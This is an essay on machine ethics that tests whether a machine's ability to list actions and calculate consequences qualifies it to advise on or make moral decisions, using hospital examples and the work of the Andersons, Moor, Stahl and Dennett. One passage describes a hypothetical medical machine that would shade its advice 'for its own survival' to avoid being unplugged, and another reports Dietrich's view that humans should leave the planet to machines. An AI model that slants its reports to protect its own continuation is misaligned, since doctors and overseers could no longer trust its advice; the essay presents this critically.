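# Does a machine's ability to list every action and weigh its consequences qualify it to make moral decisions?

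## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable, whereas computer ethics deals with what people do with their machines. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, 2009) and *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) both make this distinction. A computer can compare a great many options quickly, seldom makes arithmetic errors, and can be built to have no stake in the result. A long-running question in machine ethics is whether these strengths qualify it to make moral decisions, or to hold the positions in which people now make them.

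### One bed and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Patient A is 35 and patient B is 70. A has an 80 percent chance of surviving with the bed and 50 percent without it, while B has a 60 percent chance with it and 10 percent without. If they survive, A can expect to live another 40 years and B another 10.

A calculating program would start by listing what the hospital can do. It can give the bed to A or to B. It can also do something that a tired doctor might not think of at three in the morning: give B the bed and send A by ambulance to another hospital, an hour away, which has room. Suppose A's chance of surviving is then 70 percent. The program multiplies and adds, and gets this:

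| Action | Expected survivors | Expected years of life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bed to A | 0.9 | 33 |
| Bed to B | 1.1 | 26 |
| Bed to B, A goes to the other hospital | 1.3 | 34 |

Without the last row, the answer depends on what the program counts. Counting survivors favours B, counting years of life favours A, and computing faster does not settle which to count. With the last row, the conflict disappears because the transfer comes out ahead on both measures. Finding the transfer is a real benefit of enumeration, which means listing every available action and its consequences before choosing.

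But the gain depends on the 70 percent estimate being right. If A's true chance after an hour in an ambulance is 40 percent, the transfer yields 1.0 survivors and 22 years, and the program has made a worse choice on both measures than it would have from the two-row list. A longer list of options helps only if its estimates are good.

Researchers in the field have considered such decisions from early on. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor imagined robots distributing help after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. He thought they would eventually have to decide whom to help first, and that they might do it more competently and fairly than people. Allen and colleagues instead asked how we would feel if an automated medical system denied someone we love a life-saving operation.

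### What the words mean

Act utilitarianism is the theory that the right act, of all those available, is the one likely to bring the greatest net good, counting everyone affected equally. The program above follows this theory once somebody has told it what to count as good. The theory suits a calculator unusually well because a programmer can at least try to write down what "all those available", "the greatest net good" and "counting everyone affected equally" mean. This is probably why the discussion keeps coming back to it, even among people who don't accept it. Anderson and Anderson are among them. They object that it can justify sacrificing one person for a greater total, and that it ignores what people deserve because of past actions. For example, the table has no column for a promise a doctor made this morning to give A the bed.

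Impartiality means giving equal weight to the similar interests of everyone affected. A decision-maker with nothing at stake can still be partial. A hospital program has no relatives among the patients and no fear of a lawsuit, so it lacks two motives that could bias a doctor's judgment. But it would be partial if it gave extra points to patients with private insurance.

This confusion appears in the literature. When Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos interviewed the Andersons for *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), they suggested that AI agents are impartial because they are mechanical. The Andersons make the weaker claim that people could build an impartial machine. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they argue that evolution has biased humans towards themselves, that designers can leave this bias out of a machine, and that machines "could be taught to be more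 ethical". If a machine's impartiality depends on its designers, they can fail to achieve it.

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Allen and colleagues describe moral agency as a set of criteria for attributing responsibility to humans, and note that many philosophers and lawyers take it to require a sentient being with free will. "Artificial moral agent" is a looser term for a machine said to act on moral considerations, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible. Allen and colleagues use it for systems that act as if they were moral agents, and postpone the question of whether such systems could actually be moral agents. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of machine ethics systems, avoids the phrase "autonomous moral agent" because "agent" is open to dispute and "autonomous" has different meanings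 in different systems.

Moor drew a finer distinction among four kinds of agent. He introduced it in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) and restated it several times.

- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount is one, and so is a cockpit alarm that warns of a collision.
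- An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical principles and reasons from them. It can handle a variety of situations, and when principles conflict it can work out a reasonable resolution.
- A *full ethical agent* can also make and often justify ethical judgments, and it has the features we usually attribute to people: consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

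The bed program looks like an explicit agent because it applies a principle and can cite that principle to justify its choices. But it does only one job and cannot handle a second principle that conflicts with the first, such as the duty to keep a promise. A program that merely ranks patients by a committee's score looks closer to the cash machine. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be a matter of degree, and the bed program seems to be such a case.

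Moor recommends that research aim for explicit agents, arguing that full agents may never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. Anderson and colleagues report the same target. The classification is still used and still questioned. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

### The argument in five steps

With those terms in hand, the case for giving the machine the job goes like this:

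1. The machine lists every available action.
2. It predicts the consequences of each action accurately, and values them accurately.
3. It has no interest of its own, and so weighs everyone alike.
4. Whoever does this picks right acts more reliably than people do.
5. Whoever picks right acts more reliably should hold the role.

If all five steps are true, the machine should hold the role. Steps 1 to 3 describe the machine, step 4 connects that description to acting rightly, and step 5 connects acting rightly to holding the role. Someone can therefore accept the description and still reject the conclusion, although it is easy to assume that one follows from the other.

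The word "every" in step 1 is stronger than the argument needs. Step 4 only compares the machine with people, who also overlook options, so it might be enough for the machine to list more of the good options than a doctor does. Anyone making this weaker claim would then have to show, for the particular job, that the options the machine misses matter less than the ones the doctor misses.

Step 2 combines two abilities, and a machine can have one without the other. The first is predicting outcomes, such as A's 70 percent chance after the transfer. This takes medicine and statistics, and the hospital can check such predictions against what happens to its patients. The second is deciding whether to count years of life or survivors, a value judgment that no later record of outcomes can show to be mistaken. The problem in step 3 is the inference marked by "and so", as the insurance example shows.

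Step 4 takes for granted that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, impartially added up. Someone who thinks that A's promise matters in its own right can grant every number in the table and still deny that the program found the right act. (The argument could survive with a different moral theory in place of act utilitarianism, but then steps 1 to 3 would have to describe a machine that is good at whatever the new theory asks for.)

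Moor gives a reason to doubt step 5. A robot may be competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, but she would probably still prefer to decide for herself, and justifiably so. Judging competence, Moor writes, is "only part of the overall assessment"; we must also ask whether it is appropriate to use this decision-maker in this situation. He adds that we usually don't let other people make our ethical decisions for us, however good they are at it. His argument still leaves room for machines where humans are too biased or incompetent to be fair or efficient, such as in disaster relief. The intensive-care bed is closer to disaster relief than to the meal, because neither patient can settle the matter alone.

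Neither the Andersons nor Stahl asserts the whole argument. The Andersons say that a machine *might* have an advantage over people in following act utilitarianism, and they recommend starting with machines that advise. They also hold that we should probably not let machines act where ethicists disagree about the correct way to behave. By that rule, people would probably still decide who gets the bed, since ethicists disagree about whether to count survivors or years.

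Bernd Carsten Stahl, a researcher on computing and social responsibility, grants in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) that computers can add up utilities faster than people and that their freedom from emotion might help them be impartial. He still denies that computers "in their current form" are moral agents, mainly because they do not understand the meaning of the data they process.

Other writers have come close to making the full argument, so it isn't a straw man. Stahl reports two such views without endorsing either. Some have suggested that humans may no longer be able to live up to ethical expectations and that only computers can, while others foresee computers serving as judges.

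### Adviser, decider, answerable holder

"The role" in step 5 is vague, and much of the disagreement depends on what it covers. A moral decision role is a position whose holder advises on, makes or answers for decisions that affect people's rights or welfare. Advising, deciding and answering for decisions are three grades of role, and a machine would have to meet very different requirements for each.

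An *adviser* recommends and somebody else chooses. In the hospital, the program prints the table and the doctor decides. In this role the program needs much less than the five steps. It needs decent estimates (part of step 2) and must add something to what the doctor would have thought of alone (a weak form of step 1). Even a program that is worse than she is at nearly everything is useful if it mentions the other hospital and she can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Equal weighting still matters, since a slanted table can mislead her, but she has a chance to notice the slant. Step 5 hardly matters, because she keeps the job of deciding. All this assumes that she really does choose. If she signs whatever the program prints, the program is in effect the decider.

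A *decider* makes the choice itself. The program assigns the bed and the porters move the patient. Steps 1 to 4 all have to hold, at least in the comparative form and across the whole range of cases the job involves, because nobody checks for a bad estimate before it affects the patient. Step 5 also has to hold, meaning that reliability must be a good enough reason to hand over the choice.

Anderson and Anderson have built programs of both grades. MedEthEx advises a user who faces a patient's refusal of treatment, while EthEl itself determines when to remind a patient to take medicine and when a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor. In the long term, they hope for much more than reminders. They write in *Machine Ethics* (2011) that ideally we would trust autonomous machines to "make correct ethical decisions on their own", since people who had to manage every move would lose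 the benefit of having the machine replace them.

An *answerable holder* makes the choice and also bears responsibility for it. When B's family asks why their father died in a corridor, the answerable holder owes them an explanation and takes the blame if the explanation is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* separates several senses of "responsible". Causal responsibility requires only a causal link between the agent and the outcome, which a program that assigns beds has. Role responsibility concerns the duties attached to a person's social role. Liability responsibility is responsibility for causing harm in violation of the law, and it typically involves fault. An answerable holder needs both role and liability responsibility, and the five steps supply neither. A machine could satisfy steps 1 to 4 perfectly and still be something it makes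 no sense to blame. So this grade needs all five steps plus the further premise that either the machine is a moral agent or responsibility can rest on something that isn't one.

An incident that Allen and colleagues recount shows how the grades differ in practice. Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and did not use a particular credit card until he had nearly reached the Pacific, when a fuel pump rejected it. The card company's central computer had automatically flagged the account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from home, with no spending along the way. Allen telephoned and explained, and an employee removed the flag. The computer was the decider, and a reasonable one given its data, but it took a person to hear the complaint and correct the mistake. That arrangement works well enough when a tank of fuel is at stake, but a telephone call may come too late for a patient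 who did not get the bed.

Mathematical results bear mainly on step 1. Programs built to choose the right act, tests of language models, and the track record of systems in use bear on steps 2 to 4. Philosophical arguments bear on steps 4 and 5 and on the further premise about responsibility. Experiments on how people judge machines' decisions bear on step 5.

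## The Andersons' argument that a machine can calculate the right act

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started with the moral theory that looked easiest to program, hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts pleasure as the only good and displeasure as the only bad. Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, called it "moral arithmetic" in the eighteenth century. The Andersons took him literally and argued that a machine might do this arithmetic better than a person. Their argument covers steps 1 to 3 of the case for having a machine make moral decisions, with more conditions than people usually remember.

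### The formula and the program

In 2007 the Andersons wrote out the calculation for a single action:

Total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of (intensity × duration × probability)

Intensity is how pleasant or unpleasant the effect on a person would be, for example on a scale from 2 to –2. Duration is how long the effect would last, for example in days, and probability is how likely it is. For each possible action, the machine multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds up the results. The action with the highest total is the right one, and if two actions tie for the highest, both are right.

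The formula allows one effect per person. If a drug has an 80 percent chance of relieving someone's pain and a 20 percent chance of making him sick, the sum needs two terms for him, which a programmer could easily add. The scale is a bigger problem, because somebody has to decide that a very pleasant effect is worth exactly twice a somewhat pleasant one, and two terrible effects must both be rated –2 even if one is far worse than the other.

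The Andersons and a colleague had already built a simpler version, a program called JEREMY, evidently after Bentham, which they describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then chooses one of five labels for the effect, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three for its likelihood. The program has no input for duration. It converts the effect into a whole number from 2 to –2, and the likelihood into 0.8 ("very likely"), 0.5 ("somewhat likely") or 0.2 ("not very likely"). It then multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results for each action, and displays the action with the highest total.

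Suppose a nurse has one free hour and two patients, P and Q, who would like company. She thinks P would very likely find a visit very pleasurable, and Q would very likely find one somewhat pleasurable. Each might also mind being left alone, Q more probably than P. JEREMY would calculate this:

| Action | P | Q | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit P | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | –1 × 0.5 = –0.5 | 1.1 |
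| Visit Q | –1 × 0.2 = –0.2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.6 |

So she should visit P. Suppose she then remembers that P was asleep at this time yesterday, and changes the likelihood that he will enjoy the visit from "very likely" to "not very likely". The total for visiting P falls to –0.1, and JEREMY recommends visiting Q. Even "somewhat likely" would reverse the ranking, since the total for P would be 0.5, against 0.6 for Q. The ranking changes when P's chance of enjoying the visit drops below 55 percent, and JEREMY has no label for chances between 50 and 80 percent.

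Leaving out duration can matter just as much. If Q's distress at being left alone would last more than two hours and every other effect would last one hour, the full formula favours visiting Q, even with the nurse's original labels.

The nurse could also spend half an hour with each patient, an option she did not enter. If both patients would very likely find that somewhat pleasurable, the total is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which is higher than the total for either action in the table. JEREMY compares only the actions that the user enters, so it would never recommend this one.

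### Three advantages and their conditions

The Andersons claim that a machine following the theory would have three advantages over people. People tend to estimate the totals rather than calculate them, and a machine would be less likely to make a mistake. People favour themselves and those close to them, but "an impartial machine could be devised". People also tend not to consider everything they could do, and a machine could be more thorough. The Andersons add that speed would help when a decision affects a great many people, as a president's or a corporate chief executive's might.

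The claim about arithmetic describes existing computers, while the claims about impartiality and thoroughness describe machines that somebody could build. Anderson and colleagues are similarly careful in 2006, saying that an "ideal version" of a system such as JEREMY might well have these advantages.

The nurse's case shows how far JEREMY falls short of the ideal version. Its arithmetic is reliable, but the nurse could do four multiplications by hand. This advantage would matter much more if ten thousand people were affected. JEREMY is impartial in that it multiplies P's and Q's numbers in the same way. But if the nurse likes P, she may call his visit "very pleasurable" when "somewhat pleasurable" would be more honest. With the more honest label, visiting P scores 0.3 and loses to visiting Q. JEREMY cannot detect this favouritism because it is already in the data the nurse enters. JEREMY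 is also only as thorough as its user, since it considers only the actions and effects the user enters.

The Andersons imagine a better adviser that would prompt its user to consider alternative actions and everyone those actions affect. Such a program might well get the nurse to think of splitting the hour. Prompting her in this way does not depend on the mathematical question of whether any machine could consider *every* possible action.

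The Andersons say that a machine can follow the theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, provided it has the data that a person would also need. They regard getting the data as a serious challenge for AI, but separate from computing the right act once the machine has the data.

This separation is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it makes the claim much less useful to a hospital. Given the right numbers, a spreadsheet can find the largest total. The hospital needs to know whether the machine or the doctor produces better numbers, and the Andersons don't claim that the machine does. Two of the four reasons that Anderson and colleagues give for starting with advisers reflect this weakness. A human user can supply the data, and an adviser can hand a decision back to her when ethicists disagree about the answer. The other two reasons are practical. An adviser can serve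 a small group of people in limited circumstances, and the public will probably accept it more easily.

Other people have tended to leave out these conditions when they repeat the claim. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute refers to the Andersons' work and then says that a machine's computation of utility is more reliable than human moral arithmetic "could ever be". That is true of the addition, but the machine's answer can be no more reliable than the labels it was given.

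*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, which defends utilitarianism against the Andersons, makes a stronger claim about an imaginary medical machine called HedonMed. HedonMed calculates accurately, has no favourites, never gets tired and takes no short cuts. It can find the correct decision more quickly and reliably than a person, but it still needs all the necessary information about the patient's body and mind. When it lacks the time or the information, it uses ordinary moral rules of thumb, as the philosopher R. M. Hare recommended that people do. The paper acknowledges that the technology for such a machine does not exist yet.

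Another feature of HedonMed casts doubt on step 3, the claim that the machine has no interest of its own. According to the paper, HedonMed must give answers that its users find agreeable "for its own survival". If it calculated that a decision would seem inhumane enough to make everyone want to unplug it, it would have a decisive reason to withhold that decision. A utilitarian can defend this, since an unplugged machine helps nobody. But a doctor reading HedonMed's advice could no longer tell whether it was the best option or only the best one that would not get the machine switched off.

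### Why the Andersons reject the theory they programmed

The Andersons reject act utilitarianism but consider it a good starting point. They suggest that a machine following it would probably be more ethically sensitive than many people.

Anderson and colleagues set four tests for a theory of right action. It should be consistent, so the same act is never both right and wrong in the same circumstances. It should be complete, covering any dilemma. People should be able to follow it in practice, and its results should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They accept that hedonistic act utilitarianism is consistent and complete and can be made practical, but say that most ethicists think it fails the test of intuition.

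The Andersons' example is killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Suppose JEREMY's user scores each survival as 2 and each death as –2, and rates every outcome "very likely", which multiplies each score by 0.8. Killing the one person yields 8 for the five who live and –1.6 for the one who dies, a total of 6.4. Sparing him yields –6.4. Killing him therefore scores higher even if everyone is equally important. The user cannot record that he has a right not to be killed. She can only lower the score for his death, which is already at the bottom of the scale. She also cannot enter what people deserve, because the formula adds up only future effects.

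The Andersons prefer an approach that the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed in 1930. Ross held that we have several prima facie duties, each of which binds us unless a stronger duty overrides it. The Andersons give an example in which these duties conflict. You have promised to clean out the overflowing gutters on your elderly parents' house today. As you are leaving, a friend whose car has broken down calls to ask for a ride and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity, the duty to keep promises, is a reason to clean the gutters, and gratitude is a reason to help your friend. Beneficence, the duty to do good, is a reason to do either.

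Ross's other duties are to make amends for wrongs you have done, to treat people as they deserve, to avoid causing harm, and to improve yourself. Avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good, which explains the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

But Ross had no method for resolving conflicts between duties except intuition. The Andersons object that this lets people choose whichever duty suits them, and that without a decision procedure the theory could fail all four tests. They propose having a program learn a principle from cases where ethicists agree, as they did for the medical adviser MedEthEx.

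The machine's three advantages are clearest under Bentham's theory, which the Andersons reject, and less clear under Ross's. Anderson and colleagues say that fixed weights for the duties would not capture how they relate to each other, so the machine has no simple sum to calculate. Impartiality changes even more. For Ross, you owe your parents help with their gutters because you promised them, and you owe this particular friend a ride because she once helped you. A machine that gave equal weight to a stranger's gutters would be making a mistake. Ross even allows a special duty to yourself. A machine could still help by refusing to bend the rules in its user's favour. Its thoroughness is also as useful as before, since it might find another option, such as paying for your friend's taxi.

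A committed utilitarian can avoid this problem by sticking with the original theory. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends this reply, and denies that letting intuitions override a moral theory's results is a long-term strength of the theory. The paper leaves open whether the exceptions we make in everyday life are justified. But on this view, HedonMed would override a competent patient's refusal of treatment on the rare occasions when her welfare required it. A hospital that holds that patients have a right to refuse would have to count those decisions as wrong, however accurate the calculation.

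### Doing the right thing without being responsible for it

Some philosophers doubt that machines will ever have the consciousness and free will they think a moral agent needs. The Andersons reply that this objection confuses doing the right thing with being morally responsible for doing it. They agree that responsibility requires free will and the ability to act intentionally. But they argue that to do the right thing, a machine only has to act as morality requires and be able to justify its action by citing an acceptable principle that it is following.

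The requirement to justify the action rules out lucky guesses, such as a coin toss that happens to pick the right option, because they rest on no principle. It also rules out a program that has learned to give correct answers but cannot explain them. The Andersons say such a program lacks something essential to being accepted as an ethical agent. They compare this with Immanuel Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. The comparison is loose, because Kant was interested in the agent's motive. A machine that prints out its principle shows how it reached its answer, which may be all a hospital needs, but the printout is not evidence of a motive.

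Suppose Q's daughter asks why nobody visited her father. JEREMY can display both totals and its rule of choosing the action with the higher one. But the nurse labelled P's enjoyment "very likely", so she has to explain that part.

The Andersons treat emotion much as they treat free will. People need empathy to be sensitive to suffering, and they get it by having had similar feelings themselves. But the Andersons see no clear reason why a machine could not learn to take suffering into account without feeling anything. They point out that emotions also carry people away and stop them from doing what they know is right.

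In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the Andersons welcome their machines' inability to be responsible. They don't want machines that can act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for any bad behaviour. So even if their argument succeeds completely, it supports a machine that advises or decides while people remain answerable. It does not settle whether those people can always be blamed, or whether some decisions fall into what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

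### From less biased machines to moral saints

Other writers have claimed much more. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) quotes or describes several of them. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live flawlessly as moral saints, "but a robot could". In 2001 the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that our genes make us immoral, and that humans should leave the planet to machines that would be a vast improvement on us. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that autonomous military robots could overcome the failings of human soldiers. In his view, the robots would not rape or pillage, and their designers would program them to follow the laws of war.

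Arkin's argument covers self-preservation as well as greed and cruelty. A frightened soldier may shoot too soon because he wants to stay alive, but engineers don't have to build that motive into a robot.

Alejandro Rosas, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, gives the best explanation of why such machines might act better than people. He thinks people usually know the moral norms but break them because they are tempted to favour themselves, their relatives or their group. A machine free of these temptations would have what Kant called a holy will, and would follow the moral law spontaneously. If Rosas is right about why people do wrong, this is a better argument than the one about arithmetic, since it doesn't depend on reducing morality to a sum.

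A machine that feels no temptation can still do wrong by mistake, or because its owner tells it to. Without human motives, it also lacks some of the motives that restrain people. A soldier disgusted by an order to shoot prisoners may refuse, but a robot that feels nothing will refuse only if somebody has programmed it to recognise the order as unlawful.

The Andersons share Dietrich's view of human bias, but they don't want humanity to die out. They hope robots that behave more ethically than most people could serve as role models, and that we would improve by interacting with them.

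In 1952 Roderick Firth described an earlier philosophical model of an unbiased judge, an imaginary "ideal observer" whose reactions would determine whether an act is right. The observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine every alternative and its consequences at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Someone who accepts Firth's theory could see a computer as a rough approximation of this observer, but no machine has the first two traits, which are perfect versions of steps 1 and 2.

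Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose an adviser that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer. They drop Firth's assumption that there is one correct answer for everybody, and their adviser would take into account the user's own principles and values. They argue that it would enhance people's moral autonomy and keep the benefits of intuition and emotion without drawbacks such as prejudice.

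Two nurses might consult this adviser about P and Q. One cares most about relieving loneliness and the other about keeping promises, and Q was promised a visit yesterday. The adviser could correctly send them to different patients, because "right" now means something like "what you would choose by your own values if you thought it through without bias". This standard is much easier to meet than Firth's, but it suits an adviser better than a machine that makes the decision itself. Before a machine could allocate the hospital's one free bed, somebody would have to say whose values it should use.

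Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, also draw on the ideal observer. They want to use AI to counter ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgment, and their test case is allocating kidneys for transplant. People can recognise these faults in their own thinking. A doctor who learns that she misread a patient's age will want to reconsider her decision, whatever moral theory she holds.

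### Better by what standard?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a machine can be morally better than us only if there is a standard to judge it by, which they think requires objective moral truths that people can know. Some philosophers deny that such truths exist, and others think we cannot know them. Consistency is not much of a virtue without this knowledge, because a machine with the wrong principle will make the same mistake every time. In chess we can see who won, but if a self-driving car goes off a cliff and kills its passenger to save five people in another car, there is no agreed result to check the decision against. And if a machine discovered new moral truths, we would have to take its superiority on faith.

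This is a good objection to Gips and Dietrich, whose argument requires machines to be better in general. It also applies to the dispute over whether to count survivors or years of life. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins go too far in requiring objective moral truths. Two people who disagree about whether such truths exist can still agree that a nurse who forgot about Q made a worse decision than one who considered both patients. To compare decisions, they only need to share a standard for the case at hand. Rosas similarly says that few of us would dismiss the declaration of human rights as a fiction. He thinks this gives us a minimal body of moral knowledge that machines should share, even though rights sometimes conflict.

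In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that a machine could do better than a human even where people disagree about what is right. In their example, a car must either swerve into a tree, killing the person inside, or continue and kill a child. A human driver has a split second and acts on instinct, but a self-driving car might have time to take the moral considerations into account. They say it is morally better to do this before a life-and-death decision, if possible, so the machine could act better than the human. They point out that their argument doesn't assume moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.

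They are right about that, but they have described a better procedure, which may not lead to a better act. Suppose the manufacturer has programmed the car to give its owner's life a hundred times the weight of anyone else's. The car will weigh both lives explicitly, in plenty of time, and kill the child. A human driver who swerved on instinct would have done better by most people's standards. Formosa and Ryan treat the choice of the car's principles as a separate problem, and their argument works if those principles are at least decent.

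The Andersons' rule that machines should act only where ethicists agree supplies a standard for those cases, but it also limits how good the machine can be. A program that learns from the ethicists' verdicts can do better than most people, and better than a tired ethicist, but it cannot improve on the ethicists' considered agreement, because the standard defines that agreement as correct.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* also contains conflicting views from its other contributors. Adam Poulsen accepts that unknown moral truths are a barrier, and would allow machines to make ethical decisions only within fixed limits. For example, a machine could adapt care to a patient's preferences once safety is assured. Erica Neely replies that we don't require people to have a final moral theory before they act, so we shouldn't require machines to have one. But she doesn't expect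 machines to be better or worse than us at moral thinking, except that they may be better at keeping track of all the factors. Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, says that existing ones are in no sense better moral reasoners than humans, and he isn't convinced that even a machine with consciousness and free will would be better.

Neely's view seems closest to what the arguments support. Keeping all the factors in mind is a real benefit, and people can check whether the program reminded the nurse about Q without deciding which moral theory is right.

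Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that if we hand our moral decisions to machines, we may lose the skill of making them, even if the machines decide better than we do. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that a good life includes gaining moral understanding through practice. Poulsen compares this worry to Socrates' warning that writing would make people forgetful, and says nobody has ever shown that warning to be true. Neely expects that we will go on making many moral decisions ourselves, just as she still does some arithmetic without a calculator. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously and recommend caution about which decisions we hand over, especially in caring for vulnerable people. But they think it would be perverse to refuse to build better decision-makers just so we can go on making worse decisions ourselves.

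How much skill people lose probably depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. A nurse who consults JEREMY every afternoon still judges how much P and Q would each enjoy a visit, because she has to enter the labels. She would lose that practice if the machine filled them in for her.

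## Stahl's argument that computers cannot tell which facts matter

JEREMY, the Andersons' utilitarian program, leaves it entirely to the nurse to decide which facts matter. She remembers that P was asleep at this time yesterday, realises that this matters, and changes a label. She also knows what colour his pyjamas are, and rightly ignores it. Stahl argued in 2004 that computers could not make this kind of judgement, because it requires understanding what the facts mean. If he is right, fast and accurate arithmetic is not much use on its own, since the machine may be calculating from the wrong facts.

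### Data without meaning

Acting morally requires information about the situation, the norms that apply to it and the likely results of each action. Stahl defines information as data with meaning, a definition common in information systems textbooks. For example, a blood pressure of 80 over 50 is data, and it becomes information when a nurse takes it to mean that her patient may be going into shock. In his view, computers process only data. But the moral importance of a fact lies in its meaning, so a computer cannot tell which of its data are morally relevant. It therefore cannot be a moral agent, except in a very basic sense.

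Stahl admits that the definition is too simple, because nobody starts with a neat set of data. Every real situation has a virtually infinite number of aspects. Neither people nor computers can process them all, so whatever counts as data is already a selection.

Stahl makes his case within cognitivist ethics, the theories on which moral statements can be true or false. These include utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, but not the view that moral statements only express tastes or preferences. He chose cognitivist ethics because he thought it gave computers their best chance. If there are moral truths, deciding what to do looks like a matter of getting the right information and applying the right rules, which a computer might manage without personal qualities. A theory that required sympathy or intuition would put computers at a disadvantage.

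Stahl grants that computers are fast at adding up utilities and free from emotion. He adds that they might also be good at applying Kant's test for maxims, the principles on which people act. A maxim passes if everybody could act on it. "I will lie when it suits me" fails, because if everybody did so, nobody would believe anyone and lying would stop working. Stahl points out that this test is at least partly logical, and that one might even treat the maxims in a program as its equivalent of a will. He sets aside how to measure utility, how to know the future and what a computer should do when two acceptable maxims conflict.

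But he does not count usefulness alone as morality. A computer might maximise total utility just by working properly. If that were enough to make it moral, Stahl writes, "Even a working water tap would be moral". The tap, like Moor's watch, is only an ethical impact agent.

### The old lady and the lorry

In Stahl's main example, somebody pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. A video of the pusher's arms might look the same whatever the circumstances. If a mad skater was hurtling towards her, the push may have been a rescue. If she asked for it, he was doing what she wanted. If he wanted a lorry to hit her, it was murder or attempted murder, depending on whether it did. It also matters whether she crossed safely, whether a bird startled him at that moment, and whether he had taken drugs that affected his judgment.

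A programmer could try to write down what makes the difference. Suppose she starts with the rule that pushing someone out of the path of a fast-moving object is a rescue. The skater would only have bruised the old lady, while the lorry could have killed her, so the rule must also compare dangers. But the skater may have already swerved, or the pusher may have acted in anger without seeing him. The old lady may have been a stuntwoman rehearsing a scene. Each exception depends on a kind of fact that the previous version of the rule did not cover.

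Stahl concludes that no algorithm can decide in advance which data are relevant. He thinks people can tell because they are in the situation and create what is relevant through their interactions.

Choosing a moral theory shortens the list of possibly relevant facts, but not enough. An act utilitarian can treat the pusher's motive as a separate question about whether to blame him, but still has to predict whether the push will hurt the old lady. That could depend on her hips, the height of the kerb or whether the lorry driver is looking at his phone. A Kantian has to describe the act before applying the logical test. "I will push people when I feel like it" and "I will push people out of danger" could both describe this push, and only somebody who knows which facts matter can choose between them.

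Stahl also says that an act's moral quality is socially constructed and depends on no objective criteria. Many utilitarians and Kantians would reject this, so the setting he chose is less favourable to computers than he intended. He could drop the claim without losing much, because someone who believes in objective moral truths still has to know which ordinary facts those truths depend on.

The more serious problem is that Stahl's conclusion doesn't follow from his example. The example shows that nobody can list all the relevant facts before seeing the case. People don't have such a list either, but work out what matters when they see the case. The example gives no reason why a program couldn't do the same, perhaps after learning from many other cases. To rule this out, Stahl has to rely on his claim that working out relevance requires understanding meaning.

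### The frame problem

AI researchers had met a similar difficulty long before, in tasks unrelated to morality. Suppose a programmer tells a program, in formal logic, that painting a box changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. The program then paints the box blue and moves it into the garden. It cannot conclude that the box is still blue, because its rules don't exclude the possibility that moving a box changes its colour. The programmer has to add a statement that it doesn't, and a similar statement for almost every combination of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that means almost 100,000 statements. This is the original frame problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved it.

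In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the name "frame problem" for a wider problem, still unsolved, of how to use the right part of what you know at the right time. He imagined three robots. The first, R1, has to save its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon. R1 knows this, but pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too.

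The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before performing it. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, while it is working out how many times the wheels will turn. The designers then teach R2D1 to ignore irrelevant consequences, but its bomb also explodes while it is outside the room, listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

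R1D1 is very good at listing consequences, but it is destroyed because it spends its time listing them. Better predictions would not save it. Dennett supposes that it knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon. The robot still has to find that number among the probabilities of a noisy wheel, a door that opens outwards and a live elephant in the room. It needs to use a small part of its knowledge, "[w]ell-chosen, but not chosen by exhaustive consideration". So a machine could be excellent at listing consequences and estimating their probabilities, as steps 1 and 2 of the case for machine decision-makers require, and still be useless in an emergency.

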